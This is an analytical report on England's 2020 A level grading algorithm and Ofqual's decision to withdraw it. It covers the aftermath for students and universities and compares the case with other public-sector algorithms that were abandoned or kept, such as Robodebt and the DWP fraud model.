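The board met at 15:30 to discuss the mock appeals, before Williamson had signed his direction. It considered doing nothing. It also discussed giving students their CAGs wherever these were higher than the calculated grades, which it did three days later. Williamson's signed direction arrived at 17:52. He wrote that students who appealed successfully should receive their mock grade, and he asked Ofqual to define a valid mock.

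On Friday 14 August Ofqual's staff gave the board a paper on the direction with three alternatives to adopting it as written:

| Option | What it would have meant |
|---|---|
| Make no change | Keep the calculated grades and the existing grounds of appeal |
| Adopt the policy in part | Allow appeals based on mocks, and possibly coursework, but award no grade above the CAG |
| Issue CAGs to all students | Give public confidence more weight than the maintenance of standards |

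The board adopted part of the policy. Members feared that rejecting the minister's published plan would further damage confidence, but they would not award a grade higher than the one a student's teachers had submitted.

A serious practical weakness of this compromise was that the exam boards would have had to restore teachers' grades through individual cases, with a deadline of 7 September. The model had lowered about 280,000 A level grades below the CAG, and most schools had used mocks when they decided their CAGs, so many of the students affected might have had evidence for an appeal. If they won, they would receive at most the CAG that Ofqual already had on file. Pearson, one of the boards, warned Ofqual on Saturday that most centres would have suitable evidence and that the plan could lead to calls to give everyone their CAG.

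### The weekend of 15 and 16 August

Ofqual published its rules for mock appeals on Saturday 15 August. They contradicted the government's promise, because a student whose mock grade was better than their centre assessment grade (CAG) would get only the CAG. Williamson and Nick Gibb, the schools minister, asked Ofqual to remove the guidance and its board to reconsider. Ofqual took it down that night.

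Williamson was also considering direct limits on how far the model could lower a grade. Ofqual worked out how many grades each limit would change:

| Proposed limit | A level grades changed | GCSE grades changed |
|---|---|---|
| No grade more than one below the CAG | 25,175 (3.5%) | 237,528 (5.0%) |
| No student lowered to a U, a fail | 10,731 (1.5%) | 38,384 (0.8%) |
| No fall from grade 4 or above to 3 or below in GCSE English language or maths | Not applicable | 99,312 (2.1%) |

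These limits would have removed some of the most damaging results while keeping most of the model. But GCSE results were due on Thursday, and the largest GCSE exam board said it could not reissue them by then. The limits would also have left most of the lowered A level grades unchanged, since these were only one grade below the CAG.

The board met three times on Sunday 16 August. At 13:00 Taylor argued that mock appeals without a cap would conflict with Ofqual's statutory duties, while other members thought Ofqual could not keep the cap after the minister's public promise. Support then grew for using CAGs in the GCSE results, which students had not yet received. Members recognised that they would have to do the same for A levels. They agreed to drop the cap for the time being, and Taylor went to ask Williamson about a move to CAGs.

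Ofqual's senior staff were also urging the board to adopt CAGs. Cath Jadhav, the director of standards, expected CAGs to lead to more unfairness but supported them because they were the quickest alternative and might preserve some trust. Most of the executive team considered them the fairest option left. This was a limited endorsement, because the main alternative was the mock appeals and there was no time to build a better model.

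At 17:00 Taylor reported that Williamson understood the difficulties but still preferred appeals over CAGs. The board nevertheless reached a preliminary decision to use CAGs. Members thought confidence in the model had fallen too far for mock appeals to restore it, and they could not be sure that the exam boards could process the appeals in time. They also saw mock appeals as a risk to standards and equality.

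Taylor told Williamson that the board intended to award CAGs and wanted to consult his department first. At 21:30 the board decided to award the higher of the CAG and the calculated grade. Members now judged this consistent with Ofqual's objectives in the exceptional circumstances. Taylor announced the decision on the BBC at 16:00 the next day, and on 19 August Ofqual amended its formal requirements to match.

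### Equality law and the threat of legal action

The public sector equality duty, part of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect the groups the Act protects. A body can breach the duty by failing to consider these effects properly, but the duty does not require equal results. Ofqual had considered the effects repeatedly before results day, but on 14 August Rebecca Hilsenrath, chief executive of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, raised concerns about missing data and assessments. Ofqual sent the commission a full comparison of attainment gaps on 7 September, three weeks after the withdrawal.

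The equality assessment before the board on 14 August was about the mock appeals, not the model. Ofqual's staff found that students who had missed their mocks through illness might have no way to appeal. Disabled students might have sat theirs before their school had arranged the adjustments they needed, and disadvantaged students might be less likely to appeal at all. The staff warned that the plan could lead to indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. They also suggested that giving all students their centre assessment grades might do less harm. Equality concerns therefore influenced the withdrawal, but mainly as an argument against the minister's plan for mock appeals.

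The campaign groups Foxglove and the Good Law Project were also each supporting students who were preparing claims against Ofqual for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. One of Foxglove's main arguments was that the model graded schools, when the law required Ofqual to ensure that grades reflected what each student knew. Foxglove also relied on data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

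Ofqual responded to the data protection argument by saying that grading was not solely automated. In a privacy statement published on results day, it pointed out that teachers had produced the CAGs and rank orders and that other staff had signed them off. The rank orders support this position well, because a teacher's decision to place one student above another could determine which of them got a B. The CAGs support it much less, because they had no effect on the calculated grade in large classes. Teachers also had no chance to correct a student's result before the boards issued it. The withdrawal came before any court could rule on the question.

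Legal risk probably added to the pressure, but there is little evidence that it decided the withdrawal. Ofqual had known about the risk since April, and in July had used it as an argument against changing the model at a late stage. In the minutes that Bauckham quotes from the 17:00 meeting on 16 August, the board gives several reasons for preferring CAGs and does not mention litigation. But a public body facing a lawsuit might be careful about what it wrote down, so this omission is not conclusive.

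### Public confidence, politics and appeals

Bauckham said the reason for the decision was that, by 16 August, the public response had shown that people lacked confidence in the model. Collier gave the same reason when she resigned on 25 August, writing that statistical standardisation had not commanded public confidence anywhere in the UK.

The record from results day to the withdrawal contains no new finding of bias. The GCSE figures Ofqual sent to the department on 14 August showed the same mixed pattern as the A level figures, with larger reductions for richer students at the higher grades and for poorer students at the lower ones. Board members worried about unfairness, and on Saturday some of them asked Taylor to remedy any that Ofqual could identify and to prevent a repeat at GCSE. But they did not conclude that the model had discriminated against a particular group.

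Ministers have since been harsher about the model. Williamson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it was "quite clearly wrong", and Boris Johnson, prime minister in 2020, said that the algorithm had not worked, according to the BBC. They made these judgements five years later, and Williamson was still defending calculated grades the day before the results.

Political pressure affected the outcome, but it did not force Ofqual to adopt CAGs. Williamson announced the mock appeals before Ofqual had agreed to them, then objected to the cap that Ofqual thought its duties required. This left the board with an appeals policy that it could neither defend nor easily abandon. On 16 August, Taylor and Collier warned that Ofqual's independence was increasingly at risk.

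Williamson blames Ofqual's resistance for the delay. He described about 72 hours of desperate negotiations, with waits of perhaps six hours for board meetings to finish. He believes Collier and the whole board would have resigned if he had ordered a switch to CAGs. Nobody can test that claim. Ofqual did oppose CAGs for most of the summer, but on 11 August it offered him a way to issue them without its approval, and on 16 August its board chose them while he still preferred appeals.

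Ofqual's short official explanation gives too little weight to the difficulty of running the appeals. According to the minutes of the 17:00 meeting, the board treated delivery and public confidence as weighty considerations in their own right. Two exam boards had said they might not cope with large numbers of appeals, and millions of GCSE grades were due in four days. Issuing those grades under the model would have spread the dispute to many more students while the A level appeals were still waiting.

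## What replaced the model, and did the reversal repair the harm?

The reversal gave students back every A level grade that the model had lowered. It did less for students who had already lost a university place, and nothing for those without a teacher's grade. It also did not make the results fairer across the whole year group. Grades now depended on how generously each school had graded its students, and independent schools moved further ahead of state schools and colleges at the top grades.

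### The higher of two grades

Under the new rule, a student's final grade in each subject was the higher of the CAG and the calculated grade. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), the guidance for schools and families, confirmed that the rule also applied to A level results already issued.

The withdrawal was partial, because the model could no longer lower a grade but could still raise one. According to Ofqual, 702,337 A level grades (97.8%) matched the centre assessment grade (CAG), while 15,939 were calculated grades higher than the CAG. At GCSE, 5.9% of final grades came from the model in this way. Switching everyone to CAGs would have taken away grades that A level students had held since 13 August and that some had already used to get into university.

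Giving students the higher of their CAG and calculated grade raised the share of A level grades at A or above to 38.1%, from the 37.7% that the CAGs alone would have produced. The rule also preserved a little of the model's dependence on school history. If a teacher had graded too cautiously, the calculated grade might have raised the result of a student at a school with strong past results, but probably not that of a similar student at a school with weaker ones.

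The exam boards could apply the rule within days because they already held both grades for nearly every entry. For vocational qualifications, organisations that had collected a CAG for the whole qualification recalculated their results on time, but others needed longer because they had combined several kinds of evidence.

The reversal also closed most routes of appeal. Students could no longer appeal on the basis of a mock exam, and schools could appeal only over administrative errors, such as confusing two students with similar names. A student who suspected a teacher of bias had to complain to the school or the exam board. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) concluded that appeals had been essential for students whose grades the model might get wrong, but nobody used the process planned for them. The new rule helped exceptional students whose teachers had recognised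 their ability, but students whose teachers had underestimated them could only sit an exam in the autumn.

### Final results and the gaps between groups

The share of grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.4 points under the model. Among students taking three A levels, the proportion with AAA or better went from 17.9% to 29.8%. The number of students with an A* in every subject almost doubled, from 7,688 to 14,568. The rise at A or above was smallest in mathematics, at 9.0 points, and largest in modern languages other than French, German and Spanish, at 22.3 points, followed by music at 22.1. Ofqual suggested that teachers of subjects with a lot of coursework had relied on coursework grades, which are usually students' best.

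There is some evidence that the withdrawn grades were more accurate overall than the final ones, at least at GCSE. A sample of students takes the National Reference Test in English and maths a few months before their GCSEs, and Ofqual compared their test results with both sets of 2020 grades. At the boundary between grades 7 and 6 in English, the test and the GCSE agreed for 84.1% of students in 2019. In 2020 they agreed for 83.8% under the withdrawn grades and 81.3% under the final grades. This was the only boundary where the difference between the two sets was statistically significant. The test does not cover A levels or other subjects.

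The table shows A level results by type of centre, for centres with entries in both 2019 and 2020.

| Type of centre | A or above, 2019 | A or above, calculated | A or above, final | Rise since 2019, A or above | Rise since 2019, C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% | 17.1 points | 8.6 points |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% | 12.8 points | 8.3 points |
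| Academies | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% | 12.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Comprehensives | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% | 13.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Sixth form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 9.7 points | 10.2 points |
| Further education colleges | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% | 11.6 points | 16.3 points |

Independent schools' lead over sixth form colleges at grade A or above was 21.4 points in 2019. It would have been 26.7 under the model, and the reversal increased it to 28.9. But at grade C or above, the reversal reduced the lead from 15.5 points under the model to 11.1.

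This pattern arises partly because independent schools have many students near the top grades, so equally generous grading produces more new As there. One way to allow for this is to compare the ratio of grades at A or above to grades below A. Between 2019 and the final 2020 results, that ratio doubled at both independent schools and comprehensives but rose by only about 64% at sixth form colleges. By this measure, independent schools were no more generous than comprehensives, and sixth form colleges were stricter than both.

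The reversal's effect on poorer students also depended on the grade. Nearly all final grades were centre assessment grades (CAGs), so the gaps between richer and poorer students were in effect those in the CAGs. These gaps, which Ofqual had published on results day, were narrower than the model's at grade C or above and wider at grade A or above.

These averages don't show the main unfairness of the final grades. Nobody had standardised teachers' judgements across schools, so two equally good students could get different grades if one school had checked its estimates against its past results and the other had been optimistic. Meadows had made the same objection to Coles's alternative model in July. Ofqual found that CAGs were on average about half a grade higher than earlier results, but could not say which schools had been too generous.

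### University places

Students whose grades rose on 19 August did not automatically regain university places they had lost on 13 August. A student who had missed an offer might already have accepted another course through clearing, the system for filling vacant places. Ofqual advised students in this position to contact the university, and was still discussing the consequences with UCAS and the universities on 20 August.

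Universities had too many successful applicants. Ninomiya explains in *Reshuffling University Access* that they had to accept everyone who met the conditions of offers made months earlier. The most selective programmes grew most, and some almost doubled their intake during the two years of teacher-assigned grades.

The change is visible in which universities students attended. Lim (2024), in *Tracking the June 2020 Key Stage 5 cohort*, compared about 285,000 students who finished school or college in 2020 with about 273,000 from 2019. The share who went to university and stayed for at least six months rose only from 59.1% to 59.9%. But among these students, the share at the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities that includes most of the more selective ones, rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, and their number grew by about 9,100.

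Although university entry rose overall, it fell from 59.2% to 57.8% among students eligible for free school meals, and from 42.8% to 39.4% among those from further education colleges. Lim warned against attributing such changes to grading alone, since the pandemic had disrupted universities too. The number of college students in the data rose by 29%, so the two year groups may not have been alike.

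*University admissions during a pandemic* (Ilie and Maragkou, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of grading. Teachers had predicted students' grades for their university applications before the pandemic, so the researchers could compare the gap between predicted and final grades in 2020 with the gap in earlier years.

The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* covers 941,708 applicants in ten subjects between 2017 and 2020. Grades rose by about a third of a grade on average, and by more at private schools. In psychology, for example, they rose by 0.41 of a grade for private school applicants and 0.25 for state school applicants. Among state schools, however, those with the most disadvantaged students had larger rises than average. Students with more inflated grades were more likely to get their first-choice course.

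Ninomiya is less optimistic about disadvantaged students. Within classes, the 2020 grades favoured white students, girls and students whose parents had better-paid jobs, and grade inflation did little to help disadvantaged students get into selective universities. The two studies can both be right about grades, because a school with many poor students may have been generous overall while its better-off students gained most. The evidence on access to selective universities is mixed. Lim found that, among those who went to university, the share at a Russell Group institution rose slightly more for disadvantaged students (4.3 percentage points) than for others (3.5).

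It is harder to establish whether students were ready for these courses. *Calculated grades, predicted grades, forecasted grades and actual A-level grades* compared teachers' predictions with exam results for 237,030 A levels taken by medical school applicants between 2010 and 2018. The predictions were correct for 48.8% and too high for 44.7%. Medical applicants are not typical, because they need very high grades, and a prediction made to support an application may be more hopeful than a CAG. A generous grade does not necessarily harm the student. Maragkou pointed to research in which disadvantaged students who entered universities above their expected level often earned as much later as better-prepared classmates, but thought it too early to know whether this would be true of the 2020 cohort.

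### Vocational students and private candidates

The rule did not cover vocational qualifications, most of which had not used Ofqual's kind of standardisation. A few organisations had used statistical models and had to decide whether to follow the rule anyway. Pearson at first thought it needed no major changes, then decided to revise its results to reflect the units students had already completed. OCR postponed the results of its Cambridge Nationals, a vocational alternative to GCSEs, to the following week. Ofqual had assurances that no grade would fall, but some students had to wait for their results because of a problem with the grading of other qualifications.

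Private candidates, who study outside a school or college, were worst off if no centre knew their work well enough to submit a centre assessment grade, because they then had no grade for the reversal to restore. Ofqual offered them the autumn exams, but these came too late for courses starting that autumn.

### The return to earlier standards

After schools closed again in January 2021, the government cancelled that summer's exams as well and let teachers set the grades without an algorithm. Results rose further, and England then took two years to return to its earlier grading standard.

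| Year | How students got their grades | A level grades at A or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020, withdrawn | Ofqual's model | 27.6% |
| 2020, final | Higher of CAG and calculated grade | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessments of completed work | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams with lenient grading | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams with earlier standards and some protection | 26.5% |
| 2026 | Exams | 28.3% |

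The 2021 system had more checks than the centre assessment grades used in 2020. According to Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, 2021* (2021), exam boards reviewed samples of students' work and found that it largely supported the grades. Schools Week's *A-level results 2021* (2021) reported that fewer than 1% of grades changed as a result. At independent schools, 70.4% of grades were A or above, compared with 39.4% at comprehensives.

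Ofqual decided against an immediate return to the 2019 standard. Its *Guide to AS and A level results in England, summer 2022* (2022) describes that year's results as a "staging post" about midway between 2019 and 2021. In 2023 the exam boards restored the 2019 standard but made allowances where national performance was weaker than before the pandemic, as Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023) explains. Wales and Northern Ireland followed in 2024, according to BBC News' *Top grades rise again on A-level, T-level and BTec results day* (2025).

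The share of top grades is still about three percentage points higher than in 2019, but the difference may not be left over from the pandemic. In *A Level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026), Ofqual attributes the latest small rise mainly to a slightly stronger group of mathematics students and says the required standard has not changed.

Students in these later years were disadvantaged because the same work earned different grades depending on when they took their A levels. Someone who narrowly missed an A in 2023 might well have got one in 2021, and an employer comparing applicants from the two years would have no easy way to know this. The reversal was only partly responsible, since the school closures of 2021 would have disrupted exams anyway, but it made another attempt at statistical standardisation politically very difficult.

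### The statistics regulator's review

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, examined all four UK grading models in 2021. Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) concluded that any model would have struggled to win public trust in these circumstances, and that the teams had acted with integrity. It also identified several weaknesses:

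- The organisations had put a lot of confidence in the ability of a model to predict one grade per student, and had not fully communicated its limits or uncertainty.
- They had published the full method only on results day and sought too little outside challenge, and statisticians had not reached a consensus on it.
- Staff had reviewed few individual results before release, although it was predictable that large differences from teachers' grades would attract attention.

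The review also helps explain how disparities contributed to the withdrawal. The regulator accepted that gaps between groups had not widened, but considered the perception that poorer students had lost out to be a key cause of public dissatisfaction. There had been little public discussion beforehand of how past inequalities in results would carry over into the new grades. A disparity could therefore damage confidence in the model even though Ofqual's analyses had found no bias.

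The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) raised a wider concern that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash, and lose the benefits. Its example was Williamson's promise in January 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". This is weak evidence of a wider retreat, since it comes from the same minister dealing with the same problem. The report bases its 40 lessons for developers on openness, rigour and public value, and one lesson is to consider whether a model is the right approach at all.

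Huy Duong, who had warned Parliament about the grading plans, argued in a comment on *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* (Whittaker, 2021) that Ofqual had gone beyond what was statistically valid to limit grade inflation. He said the public had been right to distrust the results. On that view, better communication would have exposed the problem sooner but could not have solved it.

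## Is the Ofqual case typical of how public bodies abandon algorithms?

Ofqual's reversal had typical causes, but its speed and aftermath were unusual. Public bodies tend to abandon an algorithm under outside pressure, often after trying to fix it. But they usually take years rather than days, and they rarely change the decisions the system has already made. Some keep using a system after they find a disparity, as the UK's welfare department has done with a fraud-detection model.

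### Studies of abandoned systems

In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. They found their cases through earlier research, three databases of AI incidents, experts and web searches, and built a timeline of each from news articles, court papers and other public documents. Some of the algorithms, such as those for exam grading and policing, belonged to public bodies, and others belonged to companies. By the time the paper was written, organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using 16.

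The study by Johnson and colleagues is much better evidence of how organisations withdraw algorithms than of how often they do, so its 60% figure should not be read as the share of all harmful algorithms that are abandoned. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so they were unlikely to include a system that an agency dropped quietly or that nobody campaigned against. They also counted a product as abandoned if one customer gave it up. PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, is in the abandoned group although many US cities kept their contracts.

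Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six phases. Critics discover the system or the harm it does, gather evidence (diagnosis) and publicise it (dissemination). A dialogue with the owner follows, and then a decision. In the last phase, "death", the owner stops using the system and has to deal with the effects of past decisions. Campaigns can skip phases or go back to earlier ones.

The study also distinguishes abandonment from repair. An organisation repairs a system when it changes the software or the rules around it and keeps using it. It abandons a system when it gives up that kind of automation altogether. Epic, a health software company, repaired its model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients after outside investigations found flaws, releasing a new version with different inputs and a different target. The distinction matters because greater accuracy does not answer every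 objection. Better facial recognition will not reassure someone who opposes police surveillance, and a better formula will not reassure a student who objects to being graded on older students' results.

Many owners in the study tried to repair their systems before abandoning them, as Ofqual did by allowing appeals based on mock exam results. Ofqual's final rule did not quite abandon the model completely, because the model could still raise grades.

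Owners abandoned most of the systems by choice, without an order from a court or legislature. Few explained their decision in public, and those who did usually cited the harm. Johnson and colleagues suspected other reasons, such as pressure from shareholders. Ofqual is one of the few cases where outsiders can check the reasons, because a public inquiry later obtained the board's minutes and emails.

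*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study from the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, covers only government systems. It examines 61 cancelled projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022). Bias was only one of the reasons for cancelling. Agencies also doubted that some systems worked, and others ended after lawsuits, protests or critical reporting. Because the study includes no surviving projects, it cannot show how the cancelled ones differed from them.

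### Six withdrawals compared

The table compares Ofqual's model with five other systems. Johnson and colleagues discuss the Dutch and Arkansas cases, and the other three are among the best-known cases elsewhere.

| System | Main problem | Who exposed it | Time in use | What ended it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's grading model | Grades below teachers' estimates | Students and schools | Four days | Loss of public confidence | The higher of two grades |
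| UK Home Office visa-sorting tool | Nationality counted towards an applicant's risk rating | Campaign groups | About five years | A legal claim, before any hearing | Interim sorting without nationality |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Secret risk profiles that intruded on privacy | Civil rights groups and a trade union | About five years | A court ruling | No immediate successor |
| Robodebt, Australia | False debts calculated from average income | Benefit recipients and their lawyers | About four years | A test case that the government conceded | Staff checks of actual income |
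| RUGS, Arkansas | Cuts to home care that nobody could explain | Disabled people and their lawyers | About three years | A state court ruling | A new assessment process |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Wrong referrals fell unevenly on different groups | The city itself | A pilot of about three months | The city's own results | The existing manual checks |

The Home Office visa tool is the closest comparison. It rated applicants red, amber or green, and officials examined the red ones more closely. Nationality counted towards the rating, so a high refusal rate for one country could lead to more red ratings and then to more refusals. The tool ran for five years even though the disparity between nationalities came from an explicit rule. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it in court with the help of Foxglove, which later supported students against Ofqual. In August 2020,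 nine days before the A level results, the Home Office announced that it would suspend the tool and redesign the process, without accepting the allegations.

SyRI combined data from several Dutch agencies to flag people for possible benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The €30,000 payments that Johnson and colleagues connect with this ruling went to families whom the government had falsely accused of fraud in a separate scandal over childcare benefits, so SyRI is not an example of a government compensating people for a withdrawn algorithm.

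Robodebt shows that a system can do great harm even when disparity between groups is not the central complaint. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work. The system would then issue a demand to repay benefits that had been correctly paid. The government conceded a test case in November 2019 and agreed the next year to refund more than A$700 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

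In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home care hours for people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. One of them asked the state to turn off the algorithm and return to human assessment. Officials could not explain the cuts, but they resisted until a court ruled against them. Three plaintiffs received $460,000 in a settlement, while hundreds of others got nothing. People in Idaho who had lost care in a similar way got their original budgets back, after a case that took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert fees.

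Amsterdam is the only one of these cases in which outsiders did not force the decision. The city wanted Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and tested it for bias. An early version wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality. Developers corrected this, but in a live pilot in 2023 it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model also performed no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. Dropping it was easier than in the other cases because it was still a pilot and the city did not yet depend on it.

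Journalists and litigants produced much of the evidence in these cases, sometimes after the public body had already stopped using the algorithm. Rotterdam stopped using a welfare-fraud model in 2021 after criticism from its audit office. Journalists obtained the model and its training data through freedom of information requests, but didn't publish a detailed analysis of its disparities until 2023. Oregon had been working for four years on a tool to screen reports of child abuse, and decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story about racial disparities. A US senator had also asked about bias. The story was mainly about a similar tool in Pennsylvania, so Oregon acted without proof that its own tool was biased.

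### Why Ofqual moved so quickly

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments used on people. People subject to a government system may not know that an algorithm is involved, whereas consumers usually do. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before residents learned of it. A level students, however, knew months in advance that a model would adjust their grades, so only the results were new to them.

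About 275,000 people received those results on the same morning. Students could compare their grades with their classmates', and headteachers could see what had happened to a whole year group. A person who receives a visa refusal or a debt letter gets it alone, and may take it for an individual mistake. Ofqual also published the national figures itself, while critics of other systems have had to gather evidence of the overall effects on their own. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers asked home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed algorithm would do. In Spain, a non-profit organisation interviewed women by phone about a tool that assessed their risk of domestic violence.

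The people affected also had more political influence than most. Every constituency had A level students, whose parents and headteachers could press their MPs. Visa applicants abroad cannot vote, and people who depend on benefits often have little time or money to campaign. No study has measured how much this mattered, but it is a plausible reason why the Home Office tool lasted five years and Ofqual's model four days.

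According to the study, systems are harder to abandon when other processes depend on them. On this point, we would expect a slow withdrawal, because universities were using the grades to fill places. When US courts struck down care algorithms, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry, but Ofqual could fall back on the CAGs it had on file. It also faced a deadline, with GCSE results due that Thursday. An agency that runs a fraud model has no such deadline and can go on defending it with few consequences.

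The mass reissue of grades was even rarer. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied where an organisation abandoned a deployed system, it did not reconsider past decisions. Employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and Oregon did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. Reviewing such cases takes new evidence and staff time, whereas Ofqual only had to choose the higher of two grades it already held, and universities bore much of the burden.

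### A fraud model that stayed in use

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's welfare department, uses machine learning to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. An advance is a loan to cover bills before the first payment. The model estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them. The DWP has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

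Outsiders had to press the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for evidence about the effects of its fraud detection model. Early on, the National Audit Office reported some evidence of bias towards older claimants, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an internal analysis under freedom of information law. It showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In December 2024 a minister still refused to publish the equality impact assessment, arguing that this would make the model less effective against fraud, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024). After criticism from MPs, the department did promise to publish an analysis of bias,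 according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

That analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred requests from each group and how often those referrals were correct, meaning staff refused the advance. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group. The last column multiplies the other two to estimate how often requests were both referred and refused, out of all those the model scored.

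| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral | Referral and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

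The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the referrals were much less likely to be correct. It referred people aged 66 and over 49 times as often, though this group made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for older age groups.

DWP called a result "good" if both measures were above 1 or both were below it. This is a weak test. Couples passed because both measures were below 1. The model referred them slightly less often than single people, but those referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct, so it was referring far too many couples relative to the fraud that staff found. The same problem affected people who had reported an illness, to a lesser degree.

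Non-UK nationals are the opposite case. DWP said their results needed attention, yet referrals were about as accurate for them as for UK nationals, which is some evidence that the model was responding to a real difference in risk. Even so, non-UK applicants were more than twice as likely as UK applicants to be referred by the model and then cleared by staff. The measure of accuracy also depends on the staff's decisions. Staff were not told that the model had made the referral, so they could not defer to it, but any prejudice they held would make a biased model look accurate.

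DWP could not test for race, sex or disability, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. It gave several reasons for keeping the model anyway:

- A member of staff makes every decision, and claimants who are refused can apply again.
- A high-risk referral was 2.9 times as likely to uncover fraud as a random check.
- Legitimate applicants whom the model referred waited a median of one day longer for their money.
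- Checking everyone's evidence before payment would slow down all claimants.

The department promised to retrain the model, which is what Johnson and colleagues call repair. Its argument is partly convincing, since a short delay is less serious than losing a university place. But a median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and people ask for advances because they are short of money.

The benefits were also modest. The department's top official, Schofield (2025), told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Other controls had prevented much more fraud. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP would not tell a journalist whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. This weakens the claim that the disparities were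 proportionate to the public money protected.

The model was still in use in April 2026, and the department has apparently not announced a withdrawal since. In July it sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, listed as Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In August the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its own inquiry. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) accepts DWP's assurance, based partly on classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This distinguishes the model from the Home Office tool, but other information can correlate with nationality, and the referral rate for non-UK nationals was more than twice as high even without nationality as a factor.

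In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. The reply was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave no figures for any group. The wording does not rule out the use of the advances model, which refers requests to staff for review before payment.

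DWP also plans to use more of these systems. In October 2025 it had four other machine learning models in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). By November 2026 it was testing one to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

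This case had much in common with Ofqual's, including warnings from experts, criticism from MPs and campaigners who obtained documents. Outside pressure is common both for systems that are kept and for those that are withdrawn, so it cannot explain a withdrawal on its own. Here the pressure led to more disclosure and a promise of retraining.

### What UK public bodies must publish

The UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard form for describing public-sector algorithms, in 2021. It made the standard mandatory across government in 2024, though through guidance rather than law. According to Trendall, public bodies had published 125 records by April 2026, all but nine of them since the start of 2025.

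A record identifies the team responsible for a tool and explains why the organisation uses it, what it replaced and how people can appeal. It also covers the model's design, data, performance and risks. In its record for the advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says that it trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests, and that claimants previously had to attend an appointment before getting an advance. But it withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the model, what data it used for training and how it cleaned those data. It cited a freedom of information exemption for material that could hamper crime prevention.

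A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a fraudster who knew which details lowered the risk score could supply them. Ofqual held back its formulas in July 2020 partly because it feared that schools would work out their students' grades early. That reason no longer applied after results day, whereas a fraud department can cite its reason for as long as the model runs.

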